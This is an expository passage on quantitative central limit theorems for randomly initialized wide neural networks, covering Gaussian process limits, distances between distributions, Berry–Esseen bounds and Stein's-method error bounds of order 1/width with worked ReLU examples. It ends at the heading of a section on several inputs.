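# Quantitative central limit theorems for neural networks

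## Background on random networks, Gaussian limits and error bounds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, most of them weights that multiply the values passed through the network. Training starts from random weights, so the output of an untrained network at a given input is random. In a wide network, the distribution of this output is close to a Gaussian (normal) distribution because of the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian. A quantitative central limit theorem also gives an upper bound on the error of this approximation at a finite width.

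Gaussian distributions are convenient because their mean and covariance determine them completely. In Bayesian statistics, the random network serves as the prior, the distribution over functions before any data are observed, and a Gaussian prior allows exact calculation in regression problems. One theory of how very wide networks train also starts from the Gaussian limit. Real networks have finite width, so using the limit introduces an error in both cases.

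### The network model

A fully connected network takes a vector $x$ of $n_0$ numbers and computes, layer by layer,

$$z^{(1)} = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}, \qquad z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big) + b^{(\ell)}, \quad \ell = 2,\dots,L+1.$$

The entries of the matrices $W^{(\ell)}$ are the weights, and the vectors $b^{(\ell)}$ are the biases. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately; a common choice is ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$. Layers $1$ to $L$ are the hidden layers, and $L$ is the depth. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. The width $n_\ell$ of hidden layer $\ell$ is its number of neurons, written $n$ when all hidden layers have the same width. The last vector, $z^{(L+1)}$, is the output.

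Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, use the random initialization that is usual for training. All weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Each weight in layer $\ell$ has variance $C_W/n_{\ell-1}$, where $n_{\ell-1}$ is the width of the layer below, and each bias has variance $C_b$. A neuron adds up $n$ terms from the layer below, so if the weights had constant variance, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to $n$. Dividing the weight variance by $n$ keeps the variance of the sum at a constant size however wide the network is.

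### The Gaussian process limit

Radford Neal, who studied networks as Bayesian models in the 1990s, showed that one wide hidden layer is enough for a Gaussian to appear. Fix the input and look at a single output coordinate:

$$z^{(2)} = b^{(2)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W^{(2)}_{j}\,\sigma\big(z^{(1)}_j\big).$$

The network's output is a bias plus one term for each hidden neuron. Every neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so the $n$ terms are independent and share one distribution, with mean zero and variance of order $1/n$. These are the conditions of the central limit theorem. At small widths, the output can be far from Gaussian. A ReLU neuron without bias outputs zero with probability one half, so a bias-free network with one hidden neuron outputs zero half the time. With ten hidden neurons, the probability of a zero output is still at least 1/1,024, whereas a Gaussian variable takes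 any given value with probability zero.

Deeper networks need a further step. The neurons of the second hidden layer all read the same first layer, so they share its randomness and are not independent. Given the values of the first layer, though, they are independent Gaussians with the common variance

$$C_b + \frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \sigma\big(z^{(1)}_j\big)^2 .$$

That variance is random, but it is an average over $n$ neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a constant as $n$ grows. The second-layer neurons are then approximately independent Gaussians, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

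The general theorem covers the whole function at once. Let all the hidden widths go to infinity while the depth and the input and output dimensions stay fixed. Under mild growth and smoothness conditions on $\sigma$, which ReLU meets, the random function $x \mapsto z^{(L+1)}(x)$ converges in distribution to a Gaussian process: a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This is the Gaussian process limit. Its mean is zero, and its output coordinates are independent of each other, which is not true at finite width, where they share the last hidden layer. For two inputs $x_\alpha$ and $x_\beta$, a recursion over the layers gives the covariance $K$:

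$$K^{(1)}_{\alpha\beta} = C_b + \frac{C_W}{n_0}\,x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta, \qquad K^{(\ell+1)}_{\alpha\beta} = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)\big],$$

where $(u,v)$ is a Gaussian pair with mean zero, variances $K^{(\ell)}_{\alpha\alpha}$ and $K^{(\ell)}_{\beta\beta}$, and covariance $K^{(\ell)}_{\alpha\beta}$.

For ReLU with $C_b=0$ and $C_W=2$, the recursion keeps the variance the same from layer to layer. By symmetry, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^2]$ is half the variance of a centred Gaussian $u$, and multiplying by $C_W=2$ cancels the factor of one half. Correlations do change. Two perpendicular inputs of equal length start with correlation zero, but their outputs have correlation $1/\pi\approx 0.32$ after one hidden layer and about 0.49 after two.

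The limit does not require Gaussian weights. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) uses a version of the limit for independent, identically distributed weights whose moments are all finite. The recursion is the same from the second layer on, but the first step differs because the input dimension $n_0$ stays fixed, so the first layer never averages over many terms and keeps the shape of the weight distribution.

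So far, only the weights have been random. The random-weight law is the distribution of the output when the input is fixed and the weights are drawn at random. It describes a population of networks that all receive the same input. The random-input law is the distribution of the output when the weights are fixed and the input is drawn at random. It describes one network over many inputs. A bound on the random-weight law does not carry over to the random-input law, because one network is a single draw from the population.

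### From a limit to a controlled approximation

By the limit theorem, a network's output distribution approaches a Gaussian as its width grows, but the theorem gives no bound on the error at any particular width. A network of width 1,000 could have an output distribution far from Gaussian without contradicting it. An approximation is called controlled when it comes with a proven bound on its error, so the limit theorem alone leaves the Gaussian an uncontrolled approximation.

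A proven rate does not by itself give a numerical error bound at a given width. For one output at one input, Favaro and colleagues show that the distance to the Gaussian (in total variation, defined below) is at most $C/n$ at width $n$, and that no faster rate is possible in general. However, they only partly describe how the constant $C$ depends on the network's other parameters. At width 1,000, the error would be at most 0.0005 if $C$ were 0.5, but if $C$ were 5,000 the bound would be 5, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Celli gives bounds that are explicit in the network's parameters, so they can be computed for any given width, though for general weights the rate is the slower $1/\sqrt n$. An explicit bound may also exceed 1 at realistic widths, so it has to be computed to see whether it is informative.

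### Four distances between distributions

The error is a distance between the distribution of the network's output $X$ and that of the Gaussian $G$. The choice of distance determines what a user can conclude from an error bound.

The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap between the two distribution functions,

$$d_K(X,G) = \sup_t \big|P(X\le t)-P(G\le t)\big| .$$

The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest gap $|P(X\in B)-P(G\in B)|$ over all events $B$. The convex distance $d_C$ is the same gap over convex sets only, which are sets that contain the whole segment between any two of their points. On the line these are intervals, and in higher dimensions they include half-spaces, boxes and balls. The convex distance is mainly used for vectors, such as the outputs at several inputs. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance $\mathbb{E}\|X-G\|$ over all joint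 distributions of $X$ and $G$ that keep their individual distributions fixed. Equivalently, $W_1$ is the largest gap between $\mathbb{E}[h(X)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[h(G)]$ over functions $h$ with slope at most 1. The variant $W_2$ uses the root mean square distance instead of the average, and $W_1\le W_2$.

Suppose that a theorem puts a scalar output $X$ within 0.01 of the standard Gaussian.

| Distance at most 0.01 | What follows |
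|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | $P(X>2)$ is within 0.01 of 0.0228 |
| Convex | also, $P(-1\le X\le 1)$ is within 0.01 of 0.6827 |
| Total variation | also, the probability that the first decimal digit of $X$ is even is within 0.01 of 0.52, and likewise for every other event |
| Wasserstein ($W_1$) | the average of $\lvert X\rvert$ is within 0.01 of 0.798; probabilities need a conversion |

Half-lines are convex sets and convex sets are events, so $d_K\le d_C\le d_{TV}$, and a bound in total variation is the strongest of the three. On the line, $d_K$ and $d_C$ differ by at most a factor of 2. As Zhilova (2026) notes in *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets*, the probability of an interval is a difference of two values of the distribution function, so $d_C\le 2d_K$.

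The Wasserstein distance does not fit into this order. Let $X$ equal $G$ in 99 percent of draws and $G+1000$ in the rest. The total variation distance is at most 0.01, yet $W_1$ is 10, because the rare draws lie far out. A small $W_1$ does control the distribution function, but the resulting bound is weaker. The proof replaces the sharp cut-off at $t$ by a ramp of length $\varepsilon$. The ramp has slope $1/\varepsilon$, so exchanging $X$ for $G$ adds an error of at most $W_1/\varepsilon$, and using the ramp adds at most $\varepsilon/2$ times the peak of the Gaussian density, which is 0.399. The best $\varepsilon$ gives $d_K\le\sqrt{0.80\,W_1}$, so a Wasserstein bound of 0.01 gives a Kolmogorov bound of 0.089. For vectors in $d$ dimensions and a standard Gaussian, Zhilova quotes a comparison due to Zhai, $d_C\le 5d^{1/6}W_2^{2/3}$. With $W_2=0.01$ and ten dimensions, this bound is 0.34. A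 small Wasserstein distance gives no such bound on total variation, as coin tosses will show.

### The Berry–Esseen theorem

For ordinary sums, probability theory has had a controlled approximation since the 1940s. Vershynin (2026), in *A friendly proof of the Berry-Esseen theorem*, describes the result as a non-asymptotic form of the central limit theorem. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent with the same distribution, mean zero, variance one and finite third absolute moment $\beta=\mathbb{E}|X_1|^3$, and let $S_n=(X_1+\dots+X_n)/\sqrt n$. Then, for every $n$,

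$$d_K(S_n,G)\le C\,\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}.$$

The constant $C$ is the same for all distributions, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering it. *The Berry–Esseen constant*, an online reference page, lists 0.82 in 1967, 0.7056 in 2006 and 0.4785 in 2009. The current value, 0.4690, comes from Shevtsova's *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2013). It cannot fall much further, because Esseen proved in 1956 that no constant under 0.4097 works.

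It is an open question whether the constant 0.4097 holds for every $n$. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved that it holds for all distributions once $n$ is at least $2\lceil\exp(10^{17})\rceil$, which is far more terms than any practical sum has. Their two-term bound $d_K\le 0.4097\,\beta/\sqrt n+3\beta^2/n$, derived from Shevtsova's estimates, is more useful in practice. It is smaller than the bound with constant 0.4690 from about $n=2{,}600\,\beta^2$ onward.

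For 100 tosses of a fair coin, with $X_i=+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails, $\beta=1$ and $\sqrt n=10$, so the theorem bounds the Kolmogorov distance by 0.0469. Schulz proved that the constant can be lowered to 0.4097 at every $n$ for distributions with only two values, which reduces the bound to 0.0410. The exact distance is 0.0398, attained at 0. Exactly 50 heads has probability 0.0796, so $P(S_{100}\le 0)$ is 0.5398, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian. Schulz's bound is 3 percent larger than the exact distance.

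The same bound is much less informative about unlikely results. Getting at least 60 heads means $S_{100}\ge 2$, which has probability 0.0228 under the Gaussian. Since the error can be as large as 0.0410, the bound only places the true probability, which is 0.0284, between 0 and 0.064.

The total variation distance in this example is 1, the largest possible value, for any number of tosses, because $S_n$ takes only $n+1$ values and the Gaussian gives that finite set probability zero. The Wasserstein distance does shrink as $n$ grows. Goldstein (2010), in *Bounds on the constant in the mean central limit theorem*, proved that $W_1\le\beta/\sqrt n$, so the distance is at most 0.1 for 100 tosses. Random networks with Gaussian weights mostly avoid the problem with total variation, because the last layer of weights spreads the output over a continuous range.

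With the constant 0.4690, the bound guarantees a Kolmogorov error of at most 0.01 after 2,200 fair coin tosses. If heads instead has probability 0.01, the standardised toss has $\beta\approx 9.85$, and the same guarantee requires about 163,000 tosses, even with Schulz's constant.

Summands often differ in size. For independent $X_i$ with mean zero and total variance $s^2$, the theorem becomes

$$d_K\Big(\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n}{s},\,G\Big)\le C'\,\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}|X_i|^3}{s^3},$$

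and the standard constant, also from Shevtsova, is $C'=0.5583$. The ratio on the right grows when a few terms dominate. Bet one unit on each of 100 fair tosses, and the bound is 0.056. Raise a single stake to ten units, and it jumps to 0.22, since that one toss now carries half of the variance.

Guaranteeing a given accuracy takes more terms for vectors than for scalars. For normalized sums of $n$ independent, identically distributed vectors in two or more dimensions with mean zero and identity covariance, Zhilova bounds the convex distance to the Gaussian by $14.81\sqrt{M_4/n}$, where $M_4=\mathbb{E}\|X_1\|^4$ is at least $d^2$. In ten dimensions, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 with this bound would take at least 219 million terms. Zhilova also constructs bounded vectors whose sums have an error proportional to $d/\sqrt n$, so the constant may well be lowered, but the worst-case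 rate cannot be improved.

The scalar theorem gives an explicit bound for a network with one hidden layer of width $n$, ReLU activation, Gaussian weights, no biases and any nonzero input. The output is a sum of $n$ independent, identically distributed terms, each a Gaussian weight times a ReLU value, and after standardisation $\beta=8\sqrt2/\pi\approx 3.60$. The output's distribution over the random weights is therefore within $1.69/\sqrt n$ of a Gaussian in Kolmogorov distance. This bound is 0.053 at width 1,000 and falls to 0.01 at a width of about 28,500.

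This bound is valid but loose. In an expansion that goes back to Esseen, which He and Cheng use in their proof, the part of the error of order $1/\sqrt n$ comes from skewness of the summands and from lattice structure, meaning that their values lie on an evenly spaced grid. Fair coins have no skew but take values on a grid, which accounts for all of the 0.0398 above. The terms of the network's sum have neither property, so the true error must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Favaro and colleagues obtain the order $1/n$ with Stein's method, which bounds the distance to a Gaussian using a differential equation that characterises the Gaussian.

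## One output at one input: how Stein's method gives an error of order 1/width

The statistician Charles Stein introduced the method in 1972. It reduces the comparison of two distributions to the average of one expression in the network's output, so we don't have to compare them event by event. This average is easy to work out when the weights are Gaussian.

### Stein's equation

Let $G$ be a standard Gaussian variable with density $\varphi$. Because $\varphi'(x)=-x\varphi(x)$, integration by parts gives

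$$\mathbb{E}[G f(G)]=\mathbb{E}[f'(G)]$$

for every smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast. No other distribution has this property for all such $f$. If $\mathbb{E}[F f(F)-f'(F)]$ is close to zero for many functions $f$, the random variable $F$ should therefore be close to Gaussian.

To make this precise, take an event $B$ and let $g$ be its indicator, which equals 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere. Stein's equation is the differential equation

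$$f'(x)-x f(x)=g(x)-\mathbb{E}[g(G)].$$

Its only bounded solution is $f(x)=e^{x^2/2}\int_{-\infty}^x \big(g(y)-\mathbb{E}[g(G)]\big)e^{-y^2/2}\,dy$. Now put $F$ in place of $x$ and take averages on both sides:

$$P(F\in B)-P(G\in B)=\mathbb{E}[f'(F)-F f(F)].$$

The left side is the error of the Gaussian approximation for the event $B$. The right side contains only $F$, so a bound on it that holds for all events at once is a bound on the total variation distance.

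Such a bound requires controlling the slope of $f$. Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues (2023), in *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks*, collect the standard estimates. The solution satisfies $|f'|\le 2$ for any event and $|f'|\le 1$ for a half-line, the case needed for the Kolmogorov distance. For the Wasserstein distance, where $g$ has slope at most 1, $|f'|\le\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. An indicator jumps, so the slope of its solution $f$ jumps too. Nourdin (2012), in *Lectures on Gaussian approximations with Malliavin calculus*, closes this technical gap by approximating indicators with continuous functions.

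Suppose, for example, that $F$ is Gaussian with variance 1.1 instead of 1. Integration by parts then gives $\mathbb{E}[F f(F)]=1.1\,\mathbb{E}[f'(F)]$, so the error is $-0.1\,\mathbb{E}[f'(F)]$, which is at most 0.2 in absolute value. The true total variation distance is 0.023. The bound is correctly proportional to the error in the variance, but its constant is about nine times too large.

### The output is a Gaussian with a random variance

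Write $F$ for one coordinate of the network's output at a fixed input. Like a neuron in a deeper hidden layer, $F$ is exactly Gaussian once the layers before it are fixed, with mean zero and variance

$$A=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(L)}_j\big)^2 .$$

At every width, $F$ has the same distribution as $\sqrt A\,N$, where $A$ is the variance of $F$ conditional on the randomly drawn earlier layers and $N$ is a standard Gaussian independent of $A$. If $A$ were constant, $F$ would be exactly Gaussian, so all of the non-Gaussianity of a single output comes from the fluctuations of $A$.

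The fourth cumulant measures these fluctuations. Let $m=\mathbb{E}[A]$, which is also the variance of $F$. A Gaussian with variance $A$ has fourth moment $3A^2$, so

$$\kappa_4(F)=\mathbb{E}[F^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[F^2]^2=3\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]-3\,\mathbb{E}[A]^2=3\operatorname{Var}(A).$$

The variance of $A$ is one third of the fourth cumulant of the output. (An informal passage in the paper by Favaro and colleagues inverts this factor, but their formal statement agrees with this calculation.) Since a variance cannot be negative, the fourth moment of the output is at least that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

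The relative variance $V=\operatorname{Var}(A)/m^2$ is the useful quantity because rescaling the output leaves it unchanged. Only the last layer's weights and bias need to be Gaussian for this argument, and the distribution of the earlier weights matters only through $A$.

### One use of Stein's equation gives $1/\sqrt n$

Rescale the output so that $m=1$. Given $A$, integration by parts turns $F f(F)$ into $A f'(F)$ on average, and hence

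$$\mathbb{E}[f'(F)-F f(F)]=\mathbb{E}[f'(F)(1-A)].$$

The quickest way to finish is to replace $f'$ by its largest possible value, 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$d_{TV}(F,G)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}|1-A|\le 2\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)}=2\sqrt V .$$

With one hidden layer, $A$ is a constant plus an average of $n$ independent terms. Its variance is proportional to $1/n$, so the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Apollonio and colleagues prove this bound with explicit constants. Their theorem for one hidden layer requires only that $\sigma(z)^2$ have a positive, finite variance when $z$ is a neuron of the first layer. ReLU meets this condition, and the activation need not be smooth or even continuous.

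Bordino, Favaro and Fortini (2023), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of Gaussian neural networks via second-order Poincaré inequalities*, get the same rate using a second-order Poincaré inequality instead. The ordinary Poincaré inequality for a Gaussian variable $N$ is $\operatorname{Var}(f(N))\le\mathbb{E}[f'(N)^2]$, so a function with small slope cannot vary much. The second-order version also uses second derivatives, and it bounds the output's distance to a Gaussian in terms of how strongly the output curves as the weights change. A linear function of Gaussian weights has no curvature and is exactly Gaussian. The activation must have two continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU.

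The constants differ considerably. Take a tanh network with one hidden layer, no biases, weight variance $1/n$ in the last layer, and first-layer neurons that are standard Gaussians. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the mean of $\tanh(z)^2$ is 0.394. Tanh and its first two derivatives are all at most 1 in absolute value, and with that estimate the theorem of Bordino and colleagues bounds the total variation distance by $27.3/\sqrt n$, which only falls below 1 at width 746. For the same network $V=0.63/n$, so the bound $2\sqrt V$ is $1.58/\sqrt n$.

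Favaro and one group of co-authors improved the rate from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$. In a paper from the same year, Bordino, Favaro and other colleagues had incorrectly described $1/\sqrt n$ as optimal.

### The second use removes the square root

Replacing $1-A$ by its absolute value loses the cancellation between its positive and negative values. Suppose that $A$ equals 1.07 for half of all draws of the earlier layers and 0.93 for the other half. A Gaussian with either of these variances is at a total variation distance of about 0.017 from the standard Gaussian. Their equal mixture is only about 0.0009 away, because the excess spread of one largely offsets the reduced spread of the other. An estimate that handles each value of $A$ separately and then averages the errors cannot give a bound below about 0.017.

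Favaro and colleagues recover the cancellation by applying Stein's equation again, to a different test function. With $m=1$, the proof runs as follows.

1. The factor $f'(F)$ depends on $F$ alone, so $1-A$ may give way to its average over all networks with the same output, $R(F)=\mathbb{E}[1-A\mid F]$. This gives $d_{TV}(F,G)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}|R(F)|$.
2. Let $g$ be the sign of $R$, so that $g$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Then $\mathbb{E}|R(F)|=\mathbb{E}[g(F)(1-A)]$. (The full proof approximates this $g$ by continuous functions.)
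3. Since $\mathbb{E}[1-A]=0$, subtracting a constant from $g(F)$ does not change the average. Subtract $\mathbb{E}[g(G)]$.
4. The difference $g(F)-\mathbb{E}[g(G)]$ is the right side of Stein's equation, so it equals $h'(F)-F h(F)$ for a solution $h$. Here $|h'|\le 4$, twice the bound for an indicator, because $g$ ranges over an interval of length 2 instead of 1.
5. Given $A$, the average of $F h(F)$ is $A$ times the average of $h'(F)$. Therefore

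$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h'(F)-F h(F))(1-A)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[h'(F)(1-A)^2\big]\le 4\operatorname{Var}(A).$$

The second use of the equation produces a second factor of $1-A$, and the average of $(1-A)^2$ is $\operatorname{Var}(A)$ itself, where the earlier argument had its square root. Undoing the rescaling gives the proposition. If $Y$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance $m$ as the output, then

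$$d_{TV}(F,Y)\le\frac{8\operatorname{Var}(A)}{m^2}=8V,\qquad W_1(F,Y)\le\frac{4\operatorname{Var}(A)}{m^{3/2}} .$$

For the Kolmogorov distance the first step needs only $|f'|\le 1$, so the same proof gives $d_K(F,Y)\le 4V$.

The argument works because the output carries very little information about $A$. By Bayes' rule, to leading order,

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid F=x]-1\approx\frac V2\,(x^2-1).$$

With $V=0.005$, the standard deviation of $A$ is 0.07, but observing an output three standard deviations from zero raises the expected value of $A$ only from 1 to 1.02. The average size of $R(F)$ is of order $V$, while that of $1-A$ is of order $\sqrt V$.

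The bound $8V$ improves on $2\sqrt V$ only when the network is wide enough that $V < 1/16$. At $V = 1/16$, both bounds equal 0.5.

The idea behind the second step comes from *The optimal fourth moment theorem* (Nourdin and Peccati, 2013), which studies sequences of random variables in a fixed Wiener chaos. These are, roughly, polynomials of one fixed degree in Gaussian variables. Such a sequence, normalised to variance one, converges to a Gaussian exactly when its fourth cumulants go to zero. The previous general bound contained the square root of the fourth cumulant. Nourdin and Peccati used Stein's equation in this way to find the exact rate in total variation. The output of a ReLU network is not in a fixed chaos, but its conditional Gaussian structure makes the same step possible and the proof shorter.

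### From the proposition to a network of any fixed depth

To get a rate of $1/n$, we still need to show that $\operatorname{Var}(A)$ is of order $1/n$. In a network with one hidden layer, this follows from the independence of the neurons. In a deeper network, the neurons of the last hidden layer all depend on the same random parameters in the layers below, and this shared dependence could in principle keep $A$ from concentrating around its mean.

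Favaro and colleagues rely on estimates by their co-author Boris Hanin. He proved that the central moments of any average over the neurons of one layer, such as the average of $\sigma(z_j)^2$, shrink with $n$ as fast as if the neurons were independent. The variance is of order $1/n$, and the third and fourth central moments are of order $1/n^2$. The proof goes up the network layer by layer, expressing the fluctuations in each layer in terms of those in the layer below. The constants grow with depth, as a later section discusses.

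A deep network also has a second source of error. The proposition compares the output with a Gaussian of the same variance $m$, but the variance of the Gaussian process limit is $K=K^{(L+1)}$, and at finite width the two can differ. Hanin's estimates put the difference at no more than a constant times $1/n$. By the triangle inequality,

$$d_{TV}(F,Z)\le 8V+\frac{2\,|m-K|}{\max(m,K)},$$

where $Z$ is the limiting Gaussian. Both terms are of order $1/n$, and this proves the $C/n$ bound for any fixed depth. With one hidden layer the second term is zero. It is also zero at every depth for ReLU without biases and with $C_W=2$, because each layer then preserves the average variance exactly.

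The theorem assumes that the hidden widths are of comparable size, though $n$ can also stand for the smallest of them. The limiting variance must be positive in every layer, which is true for bias-free ReLU at any nonzero input. The same upper bound holds for derivatives of the output with respect to the input if the activation is regular enough and the corresponding limiting variance is positive. The same proof works because these derivatives are also Gaussian given the earlier layers.

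### No faster rate is possible

A single test function is enough for a lower bound. The cosine lies between $-1$ and $1$ and its slope is at most 1, so the difference $|\mathbb{E}\cos F-\mathbb{E}\cos Y|$ cannot exceed $2d_{TV}(F,Y)$ or $W_1(F,Y)$. The average of the cosine of a centred Gaussian with variance $a$ is $e^{-a/2}$. Averaging over $A$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\cos F-\mathbb{E}\cos Y=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-A/2}\big]-e^{-m/2}\approx\frac{e^{-m/2}}{8}\operatorname{Var}(A).$$

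The function $e^{-a/2}$ is convex, so the fluctuations of $A$ raise the average of $e^{-A/2}$. In the Taylor expansion of this average around $m$, the linear term vanishes because $m$ is the mean of $A$. The quadratic term is proportional to $\operatorname{Var}(A)$, which Hanin's estimates show is a positive constant divided by $n$, up to an error of order $1/n^2$. The next terms involve the third and fourth central moments of $A$, which are of order $1/n^2$. The distance is therefore at least $C_0/n$ for some positive $C_0$, which is how Favaro and colleagues show that their rate is optimal.

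The lower bound does not hold for an activation that only takes the values $-1$ and $1$. In that case $\sigma(z)^2$ is always 1, so $A$ is constant and one output at one input is exactly Gaussian at every width. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a continuous activation.

The cosine also gives a good constant with a well-chosen frequency. Total variation does not depend on the scale of the output, so we can take the cosine of any multiple of $F$. For an output with variance 1, the best choice is $\cos(2F)$, which gives a lower bound with leading term $e^{-2}V\approx 0.135\,V$. The proven upper bound of $8V$ is about 59 times this term.

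### A ReLU network with one hidden layer

Take one hidden layer, no biases and $C_W=2$, and scale the input so that each hidden neuron $z_j$ is a standard Gaussian before the activation. Then

$$A=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n 2\,\sigma(z_j)^2 .$$

Each term $2\sigma(z_j)^2$ equals $2z_j^2$ with probability one half and zero otherwise. Its mean is $\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$, and its second moment is $\tfrac12\cdot 4\cdot 3=6$ because $\mathbb{E}[z^4]=3$. Its variance is therefore $6-1^2=5$, so $V=5/n$.

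The proposition then bounds the total variation distance by $40/n$ and the Kolmogorov distance by $20/n$. At width 1,000 the Kolmogorov bound is 0.02, compared with 0.053 from the Berry–Esseen theorem. A width of 2,000 guarantees a Kolmogorov error of at most 0.01, whereas the Berry–Esseen bound required a width of about 28,500. Below a width of about 140, the Berry–Esseen bound is smaller.

The true distance is much smaller than $40/n$, and an expansion of the density shows by how much. Let $\varphi_a$ be the density of a centred Gaussian with variance $a$. As Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, note, the density of a conditionally Gaussian variable is the average of $\varphi_A(x)$ over $A$, as long as $A$ is never zero. Expand this average around $A=1$. The first-order term vanishes because $\mathbb{E}[A-1]=0$,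 which leaves

$$p(x)\approx\varphi(x)+\frac V2\,\frac{\partial^2\varphi_a(x)}{\partial a^2}\Big|_{a=1}.$$

Gaussian densities satisfy the heat equation $\partial\varphi_a/\partial a=\tfrac12\varphi_a''$, where primes are derivatives in $x$. Two derivatives in $a$ therefore amount to a quarter of four derivatives in $x$, and

$$p(x)\approx\varphi(x)\Big[1+\frac V8\,(x^4-6x^2+3)\Big].$$

*Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) has the same correction for an output with variance 1, with the coefficient written as $\kappa_4/24$. The two forms agree because $\kappa_4=3V$ at that variance.

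The Taylor expansion fails when $A$ is zero or very close to it. In a ReLU network, $A$ is zero when no hidden neuron is active, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. These failures don't affect the leading term, because the probability that $A$ falls outside the interval from 1/2 to 3/2 decreases exponentially in $n$, and inside that interval the expansion has an error of order $1/n^2$. Celli and Peccati use a similar split in their proofs and credit the idea to Dario Trevisan.

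The total variation distance is half the integral of the absolute difference between the densities. The polynomial $x^4-6x^2+3$ changes sign at $|x|=0.742$ and $|x|=2.334$, and its absolute value has average 2.80 under the Gaussian. Hence

$$d_{TV}(F,G)\approx\frac12\cdot\frac V8\cdot 2.80=0.175\,V=\frac{0.875}{n}.$$

The network's output is more likely than a Gaussian variable to lie within 0.742 standard deviations of zero or beyond 2.334, and less likely to lie in between. The event $0.742<|F|<2.334$ attains the distance. A later section covers what the excess beyond 2.334 means for rare outputs.

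For this network the cosine bound has an exact formula, since $\mathbb{E}\cos(2F)=\mathbb{E}[e^{-2A}]$ and $A$ is an average of independent terms:

$$d_{TV}(F,G)\ge\frac12\left(\Big[\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac8n\big)^{-1/2}\Big]^n-e^{-2}\right).$$

The table compares the upper bounds with this lower bound and with the leading term of the true distance.

| Width $n$ | One use of Stein's equation, $4.47/\sqrt n$ | Two uses, $40/n$ | Leading term, $0.875/n$ | Exact cosine lower bound |
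|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 0.0088 | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.00088 | 0.00068 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.0040 | 0.000088 | 0.000068 |

The bound $40/n$ has the right rate, but its constant is about 46 times too large. It guarantees a total variation error of at most 0.01 only from a width of 4,000, although the leading term falls to that level at a width of about 88. The Wasserstein bound is somewhat tighter. The same density correction gives a true distance of about $0.19\,V$, so the proven bound of $4V$ is about 21 times too large.

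The approximation for $\mathbb{E}[A\mid F]$ shows where the factor of 46 arises. The average size of $R(F)$ is about $\tfrac V2\,\mathbb{E}|G^2-1|=0.484\,V$, but the second use of Stein's equation only bounds it by $4V$, which is 8.3 times larger. The first use multiplies this average by 2, the largest possible slope of $f$, so even the exact value of $\mathbb{E}|R(F)|$ would give a bound of $0.97\,V$, about 5.5 times the true distance of $0.175\,V$. Both steps assume the worst possible slope at every value of the output, which is far from true for any single event. Neither loss depends on the activation or the depth. For any network with small $V$, the bound $8V$ is therefore about 46 times the true distance to a Gaussian of the same variance, provided that the higher central moments of $A$ are small in the way Hanin proved.

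The expansion can also replace the plain Gaussian as the approximation. For a smooth test function $f$ and an output with variance $m$, Favaro and colleagues derive, in an informal calculation,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(F)]=\mathbb{E}[f(Y)]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}8\,\mathbb{E}[f''''(Y)]+O(n^{-2}).$$

With $f(x)=x^4$, the correction is $3\operatorname{Var}(A)$, which equals the fourth cumulant. Including the correction reduces the error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. Such corrections are called Edgeworth expansions. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (2026) develops them for network outputs, with upper and lower bounds in total variation that hold at finite width.

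## Several inputs and whole functions

Gaussian process regression uses the joint distribution of the outputs at the training inputs and the new input, which a separate bound at each input does not control. For example, if the activation takes only the values $-1$ and $1$, a single output at a single input is exactly Gaussian at every width. With one hidden neuron, no biases and two perpendicular inputs, the outputs are a shared Gaussian weight times two independent random signs. They always have the same absolute value, and their sum is zero half the time, so they are not jointly Gaussian. At width $n$, the conditional variance of the sum given the hidden-layer weights has relative variance $1/n$, so the pair becomes Gaussian only in the limit.

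Write $F=(F(x_1),\dots,F(x_d))$ for one output coordinate at $d$ inputs. Given the earlier layers, $F$ is a Gaussian vector with the random covariance matrix

$$A_{ij}=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z_k^{(L)}(x_i)\big)\,\sigma\big(z_k^{(L)}(x_j)\big),$$

and the limit $G$ is a Gaussian vector with a fixed covariance matrix $K$. A linear combination $v\cdot F$ is also Gaussian given $A$, with variance $v^{\top}Av$, so the scalar theorem covers any event that depends on one combination, such as a positive average output. The event that all $d$ outputs are positive depends on several combinations at once and needs a bound for vectors.

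### Stein's method gives only $1/\sqrt n$ for vectors

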